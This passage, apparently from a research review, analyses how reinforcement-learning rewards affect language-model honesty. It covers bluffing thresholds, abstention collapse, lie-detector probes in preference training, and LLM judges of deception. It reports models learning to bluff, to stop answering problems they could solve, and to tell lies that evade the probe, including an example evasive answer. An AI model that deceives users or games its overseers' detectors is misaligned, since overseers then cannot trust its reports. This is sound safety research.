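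In general, if k of the n answers are bluffs, the expected group average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the two expected rewards gives

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

The mix of answers affects the size of these scores but not their signs, so honesty should survive if pr is greater than b, that is, if pr/b is above 1. The difference b − pr is the gain from lying in the break-even condition.

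Most of the evidence comes from puzzles in Datalog, a simple logical language. The model receives some facts and rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows from them. It can support DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, 0.6 for claiming DERIVABLE without one, and r for a valid refutation. The unproved claim plays the same role as CORRECT in the coding task. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles whose proofs were two or three levels deep. For some runs, they first raised p with extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations.

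They also trained two coding models, with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. A run counts as collapsed if the model was honest in at most 20% of the relevant test cases at the end, and as surviving if it was honest in at least 60%. For the mathematics problems, they counted answering as the honest choice. The table includes only ratios at which every run had the same outcome, and gives those closest to the threshold.

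| Task and starting model | p | All runs collapsed at pr/b = | All runs survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
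| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, which supports the prediction. But most of the ratios in the table come from a single run, and the gaps for the coding models are wide because their runs at 1.25 were still changing when training stopped. In two conditions, models also avoided collapse slightly below 1.

### Why practice can rescue honesty

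Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer but improves those that remain, because only valid refutations earn r. If the success rate rises enough while attempts are still common, pr exceeds b and honesty recovers. If the attempts disappear first, GRPO has no honest answers left to reinforce. The race in the paper's title is between the rise in the success rate and the disappearance of attempts.

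Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation by replacing the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the refutation was valid. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but under the lottery the model could not increase its expected reward by improving its refutations.

At pr/b = 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, the share of honest answers in all four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. By then their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put pr/b at about 1.07. All four lottery runs ended with at most 1% honest answers. In the nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. Four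 of the five survivors came from the same model at 0.95, so the result mainly shows that practice can restore honesty just below the threshold.

Little of the rise in the success rate came from the model no longer attempting puzzles it found hard. Late in training, attempts at 0.95 succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's attempts, and only about one of those points came from a change in which puzzles the model attempted.

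In a simulation of the race, the outcome for the two-level puzzles was uncertain at success rates of roughly 0.92 to 0.95. At 0.93, the simulated chance of a run surviving was 15–59%, depending on how the optimiser was modelled, and one of the two actual runs survived. The two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, then the eventual survivor fell faster before recovering. For a more demanding test, on the three-level puzzles at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction before they had the results that each run had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None of the three runs survived, although they ended 20–47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% under the lottery.

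A similar threshold appears in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where an agent could try to solve a maze for 1 point or walk to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. When the safe square paid 0.4, ordinary training soon produced agents that always went there. Agents could learn a useful policy when the safe reward was below their success rate in the maze. Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients, because a policy that nearly always picks one option gets little signal about the others.

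Arora and colleagues' remedy gives rare successes more weight. On mathematics problems where abstaining received a reward of 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model came to abstain every time under ordinary training, but with the new objective it solved 21% and abstained on 58%. The same change might keep a model attempting honest answers for longer when they compete with bluffing. However, Arora and colleagues wanted their models to abstain when success was unlikely, so their experiments don't test this.

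### The pull of true claims

The comparison between b and pr considers only the cases where the unverifiable claim is false. But half of the functions in the coding task are correct, and for those GRPO rightly reinforces the answer CORRECT. Because the same network answers both kinds of question, this also makes CORRECT more likely on buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition that includes this pull. An update makes the model more honest about buggy functions, on average, when

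p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × (Wₒc)/(Wₜb).

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. Wₜ and Wₒ measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct functions respectively. Each function adds h(1 − h) to its total, where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. This amount is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and 0 when it always gives the same verdict. The reward the model loses by calling a correct function buggy is c, which equals b in the coding task. Finally, s compares how far updates on correct functions and updates on buggy ones move the verdict on a buggy function. It is 1 if they move it equally and 0 if updates on correct functions have no effect.

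For the Qwen coding model, Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04 and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. Honest attempts therefore had to earn almost twice as much reward as bluffs on average for honesty to rise from the first step. In terms of the ordinary success rate, this requires a pr/b of about 2.1.

The pull fades during training because the model's answers about correct functions come to nearly all agree, and groups of matching answers stop producing updates. Honesty should therefore fall at first and then recover when the ratio is between 1 and 1 + κ. The table shows this for the Qwen coding model, with one run of 100 steps at each ratio.

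| pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy, lowest | Buggy functions called buggy, end | Correct functions called correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

A developer who stopped the run with a ratio of 1.25 after 40 steps would have concluded that the reward taught the model to bluff every time. At the same ratio, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 65% honest to 7%, then recovered to 49% by step 200. The dip was much smaller on the two-level Datalog puzzles, where runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to 84–94%, then returned to 94–98%.

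To check that correct functions caused the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model at 1.25 on buggy functions alone. After ten steps it identified 92% of buggy functions, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But after 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy, because nothing in training discouraged it from doing so.

### When honest verdicts pay too much

Rewarding BUGGY on buggy functions also makes the model more likely to say it about correct ones. This effect outweighs the training on correct functions when p̃r/b exceeds 1 + Wₒc/(s′Wₜb), where s′ measures the influence of buggy functions on correct ones. For both coding models, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.15 to 2.2 for pr/b. This is barely above the ratio at which honesty rises from the start, so almost no reward size avoids both the initial dip in honesty and false BUGGY answers.

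The runs at ratios of 2 and 3 fit the prediction. At 2, both models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, although they identified 93% and 87% of the buggy ones. Half the test functions were buggy, so the Qwen model's overall accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Changing the reward affected how often the model called functions buggy more than it improved the model's ability to tell buggy functions from correct ones.

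### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that labels everything derivable might be mistaken rather than bluffing, if it has lost the ability to recognise underivable conclusions. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, which they fitted to the two-level model's activations before reinforcement learning and then left unchanged. In ten collapsed models, the probe still scored a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92–99% of the time.

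However, the collapse had shifted the probe's scores. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. A developer who kept that cutoff would have missed many of the bluffs, even though the probe still ranked the puzzles well. The reward didn't depend on the probe, so training also put no pressure on these models to hide the information from it.

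This makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence that the models were lying in Ren and colleagues' sense, which infers a model's beliefs from consistent answers to neutral questions. The probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models would give the right answer if bluffing earned no reward.

### Chow's rule and the penalty for wrong answers

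The same comparison determines when a penalty for errors makes a model stop answering. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derives the best policy for a system that may decline to answer. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for declining. The system should then answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. It doesn't have to distinguish an 88% chance from a 96% chance, because it should answer in both cases.

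The mathematics model had the same rewards as in the experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Adding λ to all three leaves GRPO's scores unchanged, because the group average rises by the same amount. Declining then becomes the certain payoff, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ, and the condition pr > b means that the model should keep answering as long as

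λ < p/(1 − p).

Solving the earlier accuracy threshold, p = λ/(1 + λ), for the penalty gives λ = p/(1 − p). The mathematics model, with p = 0.701, should therefore keep answering up to a penalty of 2.34. In this task, a collapsed model claims not to know answers that it could have given.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed to keep answering | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | Declined 1% and 3% of problems in two runs |
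| 1.88 | 65% | Declined 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | Answered 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | Declined at least 99% in both runs |

The model kept answering under a penalty of 2.93 because its accuracy on training problems rose above 75% within 40 steps. At 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering. Accuracy rising fast enough at the lower penalty but not at the higher one could also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues saw a model recover from near-total abstention at λ = 10 but not at λ = 20. They interpret the recovery as the model learning which problems to decline. Repeating their runs with a lottery would show whether the recovery depended on the model becoming more accurate.

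Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but the trained models didn't follow it on every question. At λ = 9.38, they declined even the problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling models to abstain changed their behaviour more than raising the stated penalty did.

Che and colleagues found direct evidence that training on hard questions can stop a model from answering easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of both. Its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps, although it still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. When they stopped the rewards on the hard questions from affecting the updates, the median stayed at 1 in all three runs.

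They also found that a collapse that looks permanent may reverse. A 7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped answering easy questions by step 10 and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. Its median probability of answering then returned to 1 before step 8,000. This was a single run, but it is a reason not to assume that the collapses Bottman and Oblomkov observed over 100 to 160 steps were permanent.

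### From paying for honesty to fining bluffs

Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts and never penalised bluffs, but their comparison suggests what a penalty would do. With detection rate d and penalty λ, a bluff earns b − dλ on average, so honesty does better when pr > b − dλ. With b = 1, pr = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the penalty must exceed 0.83. If practice raises pr to 0.7, a penalty above 0.5 is enough. Making a model better at honest work could therefore reduce the penalty required.

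The ceiling should also apply to fines. A penalty for calling buggy functions correct would make the model less willing to call any function correct, and false alarms on true claims would make it even less willing. Suppose b, pr and d are as above, f = 0.05, the model is equally undecided about buggy and correct functions, and updates on buggy functions affect both kinds equally. The formula then predicts that the model starts to withdraw true claims at a penalty of about 2.3.

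A penalty also depends on a detector that makes mistakes. The checker in these experiments was exact, so a model couldn't earn r with a convincing but invalid refutation.

Standard GRPO might move the threshold too, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four bluffs, each with a reward of 0.6, and four honest attempts, each with a reward of 0.65 if valid. With p = 0.77, pr/b is only 0.83. If all four attempts succeed, each scores +1 after the division, for a total of +4, although its reward is only 0.05 higher than a bluff's. If one fails, the four attempts' scores total about −1.1. Averaged over all possible results, the update favours honesty, even though bluffs have the higher average reward. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold to about r = b for their two-level model, but they didn't train with it.

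A larger experiment would need harder tasks as well as larger models, since a model that almost always succeeds honestly is far above the threshold. The experimenter could first measure p and the pull between cases, publish the predicted thresholds, and then train several runs on each side of them for thousands of steps. Some runs would raise r and others would penalise bluffs, with and without the division by the standard deviation. If runs with the same value of pr − b + dλ ended equally honest, developers could choose between rewarding honest success more, making it more frequent and penalising bluffs. If the penalised models kept bluffing above the predicted threshold in ways the detector missed, that would show that a higher success rate does not make up for a weak detector.

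## How accurate a lie detector must be

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, honest answers should have earned more reward than lies once the detector caught one lie in three. But many of the trained policies still lied in most of their answers until it caught more than two in three.

In their main experiments, Cundy and Gleave varied the detection rate by moving the threshold of one type of probe, so a higher rate came with more false alarms. The probe could flag most lies while flagging one honest answer in a thousand, but flagging over 99% of lies meant also flagging more than a tenth of honest answers.

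### From labels to a trained policy

The probe influences the labels on a fixed set of answers, and those labels train a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the reward model, not the probe, scores the policy's answers.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the examples in DolusChat, where each deceptive answer omits, invents, exaggerates or plays down something. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples for the probe, kept 5% to test the finished policy, and used the other 58,500 for training the policy.

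The experiments simulated two kinds of human labeller. Experts review the answers that the lie detector flags, recognise lies and prefer the truth, while cheaper labellers handle the rest and prefer the lie. Cundy (2025) explains in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that people who can't properly check an answer may prefer a deceptive one, because the model can claim to have solved a problem that it can't solve.

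With payoffs of 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie, the chance that a labeller prefers the lie is

e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth)).

This gives 73% for an unflagged lie. For a flagged lie, the paper states about 5%, but the formula gives e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e¹), or about 12%. The 5% figure would fit the three-point difference between an unflagged lie and a flagged one. *Avoiding AI Deception* matches the formula, with labellers preferring the truth to a flagged lie 88% of the time.

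Most experiments first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the preferred answers, which produced the reference model for KL regularization. A separate reward model learned to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The policy then generated 150,000 answers in groups of eight, and GRPO reinforced those that the reward model scored highest.

### Why catching a third of lies is not enough

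If the detector flags a share d of lies, a lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

on average. The truth is worth 1, which gives the minimum of one third. The labels give a similar answer. Labellers prefer the lie in a share 0.73 − 0.61d of comparisons, which falls below half at d = 0.38.

Three of the trained policies show how far the results departed from this. Cundy and Gleave tested each on the same 100 questions.

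| Detection rate in training | Average value of a lie (truth = 1) | Training method | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.29 | GRPO | 93% |
| 82% | −0.46 | DPO | 15% |
| 95% | −0.85 | GRPO | 8% |

GRPO policies lied in over 85% of answers when the detection rate was below about 70%. When the detection rate was above 80%, they lied in less than 25% of answers, compared with 22% for the original model.

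The calculation fails because the policy shifts from the lies in the dataset to lies that the detector flags less often, as pessimists about penalties expect. The deceptive policies nearly always evaded the detector used in their training. If the detector flags only 2% of a policy's lies, each lie earns an average reward of 1.94.

One test question illustrates this movement. An AI running a virtual museum exhibit has made up a company's environmental achievement, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's record. The dataset's deceptive answer is a plain yes, which the probe scores above 0.9999. Changing the answer to say that nobody has verified the record brings the score close to zero, so the probe responds to more than the general wording. But the probe gave a score of only 0.0006 to one GRPO policy's answer, which said that the display used public reports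 and that "No independent verification is required".

Random checks by experts would be harder to evade, because the policy couldn't learn which answers they would check. If experts checked a random third of the answers, a lie would be worth no more than the truth, but this would take more expert labels than using a probe. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies, and a probe that flags 80% of lies and 5% of truthful answers. Training the probe and reviewing its flags takes 18,000 expert labels. If experts used the same number of labels on random answers, they would check only 15% of them, and a lie would be worth 1.55 by Cundy and Gleave's formula. With the probe, a lie would be worth −0.4, provided the policy didn't learn to evade it.

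### Why a higher detection rate worked

Even at a detection rate of 90%, the policy could in principle learn to tell only the lies that the detector misses. It didn't, and Cundy and Gleave's main explanation is that the reward model was trained on too few missed lies to learn what they had in common. About 5,850 of the 58,500 lies in the training pairs go unflagged at a detection rate of 90%, compared with about 23,400 at 60%.

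They tested this with a second reward model that learned each answer's assigned value directly instead of inferring it from preferences. It recognised about 70% of unflagged lies when the detection rate was 60%, but almost none when the rate was close to 100%. This more capable model also made evasion easier to learn. They estimate that policies trained with it became mostly honest only above a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Elsewhere, however, they describe policies trained with the ordinary model as overwhelmingly deceptive up to about 70%.

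Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the second reward model's recognition of unflagged lies rose only from 35% to 55%, yet the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. A threshold could account for some of this jump. If the reward model gives a lie a probability p of being unflagged, the lie's predicted value is 2p − (1 − p), which exceeds the truth's value of 1 only when p is above two thirds. A modest improvement in recognition could push many lies past that threshold.

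When developers subtract a penalty directly from the reward, the policy gets the detector's actual output on every answer it produces, so a shortage of labelled examples no longer keeps it from learning to evade the detector. A detection rate that was high enough for labelling may therefore be too low for a direct penalty.

A lower threshold would catch many of the lies told by the deceptive GRPO policy in the table, but it would also raise more false alarms. Nearly all of that policy's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. Lowering the threshold would be less useful for the DPO policy. Its answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were honest, so many honest answers would be wrongly flagged.

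### Learning from fixed pairs

DPO uses the labelled pairs without a reward model and without sampling new answers. For each pair it increases

log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)),

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer and π₀ is the probability under the reference model. The preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with where they started.

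According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, no DPO policy lied in more than 65% of its answers, and DPO policies lied half as often as GRPO policies on average. Their deception rate rose gradually as the detection rate fell, without the sudden jump seen with GRPO. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question instead of comparing several of the policy's own answers, so it can't easily separate the features that let a lie go unflagged from the other differences between the two answers.

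DPO could still learn how often labellers preferred lies overall. A policy that lied exactly that often would lie in 73% of answers with no detection, 12% with perfect detection, and 23% at a detection rate of 82%. The last figure is not far from the 15% that Cundy and Gleave measured. The DPO results are much closer to these predicted rates than the GRPO results are, which suggests that DPO mostly didn't learn to tailor its lies to the detector.

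The same lack of exploration makes DPO less useful for improving a model. Cundy and Gleave note that it typically performs worse than methods that sample from the policy. It would also be poorly suited to the house sale, because a developer wants the seller to discover better ways of finding a suitable buyer, but with DPO would have to collect pairs of conversations in advance.

### KL regularization as a protection

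At a detection rate of about 68%, the outcome of GRPO depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that deception fell from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference.

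The maths of the KL penalty helps explain the first result. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose every answer is either honest, with a reward of 1, or an evasive lie, with a reward of 2. The best policy then tells evasive lies at these rates.

| β | If the reference model tells them 0.1% of the time | 1% of the time | 10% of the time |
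|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 7% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

The protection depends on how honest the reference model is, and it disappears quickly as β falls. These values of β aren't directly comparable with those in the experiment, because the reward model's scores have a different scale from the assigned payoffs. But the calculation suggests that KL regularization can't explain why policies were honest at a 91% detection rate when β was very small. That fits Cundy and Gleave's view that those policies were honest because the reward model hadn't learned to recognise the few unflagged lies.

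With very weak regularization (β = 0.001) and the lower detection rate, the policy's answers always followed a template. They began with a stage direction about responding with caution, then the words "Initial reports suggest", and filled in the rest with short phrases from the context. This formula, including its cautious tone, earned a high reward and evaded the detector. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so a developer couldn't rely on odd wording to reveal evasion.

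Strong regularization also limits what else the policy can learn. Cundy and Gleave question whether it would be practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models are using increasingly weak regularization (smaller values of β).

### Larger models and a stricter judge

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training, rather than fixing it, to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, which made models of different sizes easier to compare.

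The experiments confirmed that a high detection rate leads to mostly honest policies. At a 99% detection rate, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. A lie counted as undetected if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold was used in training, so the training detector might have flagged some of these lies. The largest model's result comes from a single run.

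Larger models may not have been better at resisting the incentive to lie, despite the encouraging trend. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often by making things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. At detection rates up to 80%, the reward models built from larger models had a stronger preference for unflagged lies, which should have made the policies more deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the larger models' more honest starting points compensated for this. In most of their experiments, the reference model's own deception predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference did. A large model that had already learned to lie because it was rewarded for sales might not show the same improvement.

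As the detection rate fell, deception also rose more gradually than in the original experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the main causes were their control of the KL divergence and their shorter training of the reward model. Their results make KL control a less likely cause, because runs with a fixed β produced nearly the same rates of undetected deception.

The measured deception rate also depends on the judge's instructions. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a 70% detection rate, the original instructions gave a deception rate of 57.5%. Stricter instructions, which also covered misleading omissions, gave 74%. A person who reviewed the disagreements without seeing either verdict sided with the stricter version in 28 of 33 cases. Cundy and Gleave's original results may therefore understate how deceptive some policies were, and the detection rate needed for a given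 level of honesty could be higher than they suggest.

### False alarms and unfamiliar lies

In the main experiment, false alarms only wasted the experts' time. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version without expert review, in which every flagged answer is worth −1, even if it is honest. If the false alarm rate is f, an honest answer is then worth 1 − 2f on average, so the detection rate has to exceed (1 + 2f)/3. This minimum is 40% when the false alarm rate is 10%, and 67% when it is 50%.

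One of their policies became more deceptive at a detection rate of 95%, and they suggested that the false alarms might have given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this, even with a detector that flagged 99% of lies and about half of honest answers. Their result is consistent with the formula, since 99% is well above 67%.

High false alarm rates are still expensive when experts review the flags. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a 90% detection rate, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Probes trained on examples from Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark wrongly flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. With those probes, experts would have to review about half of Qwen's honest answers to keep the same detection rate.

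Worse, a high detection rate on one set of lies may not carry over to lies a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies in the models' own words, usually by adding an instruction to deceive, though some lies appeared without one. The probe separated the instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but at its normal threshold it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. A lie with a 9% chance of detection is worth 1.73, so rewards based on this detector would strongly favour telling it.

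These lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so some of the apparent failures may be labelling errors. But *Did you lie* found a similar weakness using 13 reasoning models that its authors had trained to lie. Detectors improved with model capability when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate when the lying came from training, which is the kind of lying an honesty penalty is meant to prevent.

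### Finding the required accuracy for a large model

The recommended detection rate of over 90% is specific to Cundy and Gleave's experiment. They used only DolusChat, where anyone who reads the context can identify the lie, and started with small models that already had honesty training. They also didn't measure how useful answers were, so honest answers were worth 1 whether they were helpful or useless. In a real task, the required detection rate would also depend on how often honest answers succeed.

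Changing the amount of data would test their explanation directly. With 234,000 pairs and a detection rate of 90%, the training data for the reward model would contain 23,400 unflagged lies, as many as at 60% in the original experiment. If policies then became mostly deceptive, the 90% recommendation would reflect the size of the dataset. If they stayed honest, a high detection rate would be keeping them honest in some other way. A second set of runs could change the payoffs, for instance by making a flagged lie worth 0, which raises the calculated minimum detection rate from one third to one half. If the average payoff matters, the detection rate at which policies turn honest should also rise.

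For large models, the experimenter should first reward deception until it is common, then train copies with detectors of different accuracy, applying the detector through labels for some copies and through a direct penalty for others. The tasks should include lies that a judge can't identify from the text alone, and useful work should be scored too. At each stage, the experimenter would need to measure what share of the policy's current lies the detector catches, using facts the detector never sees to identify those lies. If that share fell below the break-even point while the detection rate on the original test set stayed above 90%, no accuracy figure measured before training could guarantee honesty.

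## What language-model judges get wrong when they score honesty

Unlike the probes in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a judge needs only text, so a developer can use one with any model. But the developer has to tell the judge what to look for, and honesty involves three separate questions: whether the statement is false, whether the model represented it as false, and whether the listener ended up with a false belief.

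Whether a statement is a lie is a separate question from whether it misleads anyone. Honest mistakes and true remarks can both mislead, while a seller that calls a noisy street quiet to a buyer who already lives there is lying but misleads nobody.

To tell lies from mistakes, a judge needs evidence of what the seller knows as well as the facts about the house. To decide whether the buyer was misled, it also has to estimate what the buyer believes, and the estimate may be wrong.

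### Five ways to score the same conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures of deception on simulated conversations from four tasks: the house showing, nutrition advice, charity fundraising and a bargaining game. A language model that was given the true facts computed each measure. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with human ratings |
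|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive each turn is, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of turns that give deliberately false information | 0.61 |
| Deception count | Share of turns intended to deceive | 0.67 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs changed, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth | 0.79 |

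The first three measures score individual statements and can miss deception that contains no plain lie. In one example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The deception count and the deception rating are both zero, although the customer ends up with false beliefs about the screen, the weight and the battery. A seller penalised by either measure could avoid the penalty by switching from lies to hints of this kind.

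Belief misalignment's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret also did well, even though it counts learning the truth as deception. That could happen if most belief changes in the sample were for the worse, in which case the measure would fail once training had made the seller honest. Agreement with people on one set of conversations therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on those a trained policy produces.

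### Belief misalignment

Belief misalignment compares the listener's errors before and after the conversation:

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

Here φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs at the start and the end, and n is the number of turns the speaker takes. With yes-or-no beliefs, ‖φ − b‖₁ is the number of facts the listener has wrong. A positive score means the speaker left the listener worse informed.

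Suppose the buyer in the house task starts with one error, believing there is no basement. Over four turns, the seller mentions the basement, calls the noisy street quiet and invents a backyard. If the buyer believes all of it, they finish with two errors, so M = (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25.

A policy penalised by M could learn to offset its lies with harmless truths, or to make deceptive conversations longer. In this example, if the seller had told the same lies without mentioning the basement, M would have been (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so one useful truth halved the score. Spreading the original conversation over ten turns would have reduced M from 0.25 to 0.1.

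The formula also improves on counting lies because it gives a seller 0 for saying nothing useful and a negative score for correcting the buyer's mistakes. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, an honest seller describes a different house to a buyer who starts with two errors and ends with none. Averaging that change over three updates gives M = −2/3. Deceptive regret counts six changes of belief in the same conversation and gives a score of 2, near the top of its usual range for this task. Subtracting λM would increase the seller's reward for informing the buyer, which a penalty on lies alone doesn't do.

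The misalignment score is accurate only if the judge estimates the listener's beliefs correctly. In the honest example, the seller says that the street is quiet. The buyer replies that they would prefer one that isn't, and the judge then estimates that the buyer believes the street is noisy. In the nutrition example, the adviser calls exercise one of the most effective ways to boost energy. The patient, who believed this at the start, says they would rather not exercise, and the judge's final estimate is that they no longer believe it. This change accounts for half of the adviser's misalignment score of 0.33.

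In both cases, the model seems to have confused what the listener wants with what the listener believes. Abdulhai and colleagues say their rational listener avoids errors of interpretation, but these examples suggest otherwise. A seller trained on such estimates might avoid discussing features the buyer dislikes, because even an honest answer about them could count as deception.

Another result raises doubts about the measure. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest, where higher scores mean more deception. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that asking for honesty may backfire, for instance by prompting extra disclaimers, but the measure might also have wrongly scored honest conversations as deceptive. Human ratings of these conversations would help to decide between the two explanations.

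### What training against the measure achieved

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task. In some runs, the model learned to imitate example conversations. In others, they used KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad, or a reinforcement learning algorithm, either REINFORCE or PPO.

| Model or training method | Aim | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
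| Llama-3.1-8B before training | – | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison | – | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | – | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | – | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO | Task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO | Low deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO | Both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE | Low deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | Low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The reported 77.6% reduction is from 0.49 for the Instruct model to 0.11 for the PPO run, and the reduction from the model that PPO started from is 74%. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice of task performance. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in reward. Rewards vary widely between conversations, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26, but the fall would be almost four standard errors with only 100 conversations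 per model, and the held-out set contained about 2,400 dialogue pairs.

But honesty may not have caused the loss. Every KTO, REINFORCE and PPO run scored between 0.39 and 0.41 on the task, including the run trained only for task reward, so something else about this training may have made the seller less effective. Imitating filtered conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the PPO run, with no loss of task reward.

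The best run also had no reason to deceive, because its reward ignored the task. Only the combined KTO run put the two aims in conflict, and its misalignment of 0.29 was almost the same as the 0.28 for KTO without the task reward. But KTO failed to raise the task reward even when that was its only aim, so the incentive to deceive may have been weak. A PPO run with both aims, starting from a seller that had already learned to profit from lying, would be a better test. People would also need to rate the conversations, because the low score of 0.11 comes from the same measure that PPO was trained to reduce.

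### Judging whether the model knew

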